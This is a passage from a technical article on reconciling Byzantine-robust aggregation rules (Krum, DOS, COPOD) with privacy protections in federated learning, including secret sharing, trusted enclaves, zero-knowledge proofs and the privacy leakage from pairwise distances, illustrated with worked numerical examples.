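### The conflict with secure aggregation

Keeping the data on the client does not fully protect it, because a server can sometimes reconstruct training examples from an update. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack that recovered images pixel by pixel. Secure aggregation protocols prevent this by showing the server only the sum of the updates.

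In the basic version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9. The first two share the mask 40, the first and third share −13, and the last two share 22. They send

- 5 + 40 − 13 = 32
- 7 − 40 + 22 = −11
- 9 + 13 − 22 = 0

The messages add up to 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9, but no client's value can be inferred from its message alone. The distances between the messages are just as uninformative, so DOS, Krum and every other rule that compares clients would fail on them.

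*LiBRA* (2026) avoids the conflict by comparing a short fingerprint of each client's model outputs instead of the model's parameters. The fingerprint has C² values for C classes. Each client computes its own fingerprint, so a malicious client could send one that does not match its update unless something prevents this.

### Recovering only the distances

Other schemes let the server learn the distances but not the updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) introduced one called BREA, and *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) reduced its communication. Both use secret sharing, in which a client hides a number in a random polynomial and gives every other client the polynomial's value at a different point.

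Suppose one client hides 7 in 7 + 3x and another hides 4 in 4 + 5x. The clients at x = 1, 2 and 3 receive 10, 13 and 16 from the first and 9, 14 and 19 from the second. Each subtracts one share from the other and sends the square of the difference to the server, which receives 1, 1 and 9. The only quadratic that fits these values is 9 − 12x + 4x². Its constant term is 9, the squared distance between 7 and 4.

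ByzSecAgg extends this to whole updates:

1. Each client rounds its parameters to integers modulo a large prime and splits the update into K parts.
2. It publishes commitments, short codes that fix the parts without revealing them.
3. It sends every other client a share of a polynomial whose first K coefficients are the parts. The recipients check their shares against the commitments.
4. It sends a second set of shares with the parts in reverse order, along with shares of random noise.
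5. For every pair of clients, each client subtracts the shares in both sets, takes the inner product of the two differences, adds the noise and sends the resulting number to the server.
6. The server reconstructs a polynomial for each pair and reads the squared distance from one coefficient. An error-correcting code repairs false answers from malicious clients.
7. It runs Multi-Krum on the distances and announces which clients it has selected.
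8. Each client adds up its first-round shares from the selected clients, and the server recovers the sum of their updates.

Reversing the order in step 4 adds the squared differences together in one coefficient. If the differences between two clients' parts are a and b, the coefficient of x in (a + bx)(b + ax) is a² + b². The noise hides the other coefficients but has no x term, so it leaves this one unchanged.

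Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues prove that the server learns only the sum and the pairwise distances. But the scheme works less well in small federations. To tolerate A malicious clients and T clients who pool what they know, the server needs 2(K + T + A) − 1 answers in step 6. With K = T = 1 and four malicious clients, it needs 11 answers, so a federation of ten clients cannot tolerate the 40% malicious share used in most of the DOS experiments. With three malicious clients, ten clients provide enough answers, but the conditions then allow Multi-Krum to select only one client, so the sum the server learns is that client's full update.

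The savings also depend on the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, 100 colluding and 200 dropping out, K can be 200. Each client then sends about ten times the length of its update, compared with 1,000 times in BREA. With ten clients, each sends ten times the length of its update for K = 1 or K = 2.

*MUDGUARD*, whose servers compute a variant of cosine similarity on secret shares, gives an idea of the overhead of such cryptography. Wang and colleagues report that, after optimisation, ResNet-18 needs 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of traffic per round, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning.

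### Trusted hardware

Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, send the updates to an enclave, a protected part of the server's processor that its operator cannot read. Computing all the distances there is slow, so the enclave passes the work to two GPUs in disguised form. For each update Wᵢ it draws a noise vector Rᵢ, then sends Wᵢ + Rᵢ to one GPU and Wᵢ − Rᵢ to the other. When the enclave adds the two squared distances it gets back, the cross terms cancel:

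2|Wᵢ − Wⱼ|² + 2|Rᵢ − Rⱼ|²

The enclave chooses the noise so that |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|² equals the same constant C for every pair, which leaves the order of the distances unchanged. This method was more than six times as fast as doing everything inside the enclave.

The GPUs must not collude, since averaging their two vectors gives Wᵢ exactly. Even one GPU's vector reveals a little about Wᵢ. If the noise has 100 times the gradient's standard deviation, the paper's formula allows a leak of up to about 800 bits from an update with 11.2 million parameters. The formula treats the noise vectors as independent, although the equal distances make them dependent.

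### Proving that the server followed the rule

Secure aggregation protects clients from a curious server, but a server might also cheat by leaving out a client or changing the result. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cheating by requiring the server to publish zero-knowledge proofs that it followed the rule. The server sees every update, but the proofs don't reveal the updates or which clients it excluded.

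One method avoids pairwise comparison because the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of clients. The server instead scales each client's vector to length 1 and computes its cosine similarity to the mean of the scaled vectors. It excludes clients whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the remaining vectors at their original lengths. Across three datasets and six attacks, accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than with FedAvg without an attack, compared with 2.8 points lower for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store.

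This rule is weak against attacks that simply scale up an update, and none of the six attacks did this. At the threshold of 0.903 from the timing tests, all five example clients pass, so the result is the plain average, (16.2, 1.4). The malicious client, M = (40, 4), is the closest to the mean direction. An optional extension that gives similar clients more weight would assign M 84% of the weight.

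### What the distances disclose

Pairwise distances determine how the updates are arranged relative to one another, so they show which hospitals probably have similar patients and which one is unusual. Changes in these distances from round to round could also reveal that a hospital's data has changed.

A server can learn very little about the 11.2 million parameters in any update from the 45 distances between ten clients alone. But a server that controls some of the clients can learn more by choosing what they send. Suppose an honest client's update is (4, 3) and two fake clients send (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their squared distances from the honest update are 25 and 18, so the server can compute its first parameter as (25 − 18 + 1)/2 = 4. With each additional fake client, the server can learn another parameter of its choice from every honest client's update, perhaps one that indicates whether a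 hospital has any cases of a rare disease.

This attack is consistent with the privacy theorem for ByzSecAgg, which permits the server to learn the distances. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) also allows these distances to leak, along with the distances between the averages produced by nearest neighbour mixing. However, it assumes that the server does not collude with clients.

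A server with trusted data can work with less information. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) divides the work between two servers, one of which learns only two numbers per client, the update's length and its cosine with a reference gradient. Random projection helps especially here because it reduces the number of encrypted operations, and it made the scheme 25 to 35 times faster.

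### Running COPOD on protected distances

COPOD uses only the ranks in each column and the sign of the skewness, so some ways of masking the distances don't affect its scores. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), for example, a server sees distances multiplied by an unknown positive factor. If the factor is the same throughout a column, COPOD gives exactly the same scores as it would for the original distances.

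The constant C added to the distances in the trusted-hardware scheme is more harmful. It preserves their ranks, but it isn't added to the zeros on the diagonal. If C is large, every column has one zero far below the other values, so the skewness is negative in every column and COPOD chooses the left tail. In the five-client example, M's Euclidean score would fall from 8.05 to 6.44, and its weight in DOS would double to 0.06. The enclave has C, so it can subtract it before COPOD runs.

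ByzSecAgg gives the server the squared Euclidean distances, apart from rounding, so COPOD can run unchanged on their square roots. DOS also needs cosine distances, which require the vectors' lengths. The clients could supply these by including a known vector of zeros in the comparison, but this would reveal the length of each client's vector to the server.

The last step would also need to change, because DOS uses unequal weights. The clients could multiply their shares by whole-number weights before adding them, using 370 for a weight of 0.37, for instance. Rounding to thousandths would reduce the weight of a lone, very distant attacker, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with ten clients, to zero. The attacker's vector could then be any length without affecting the model.
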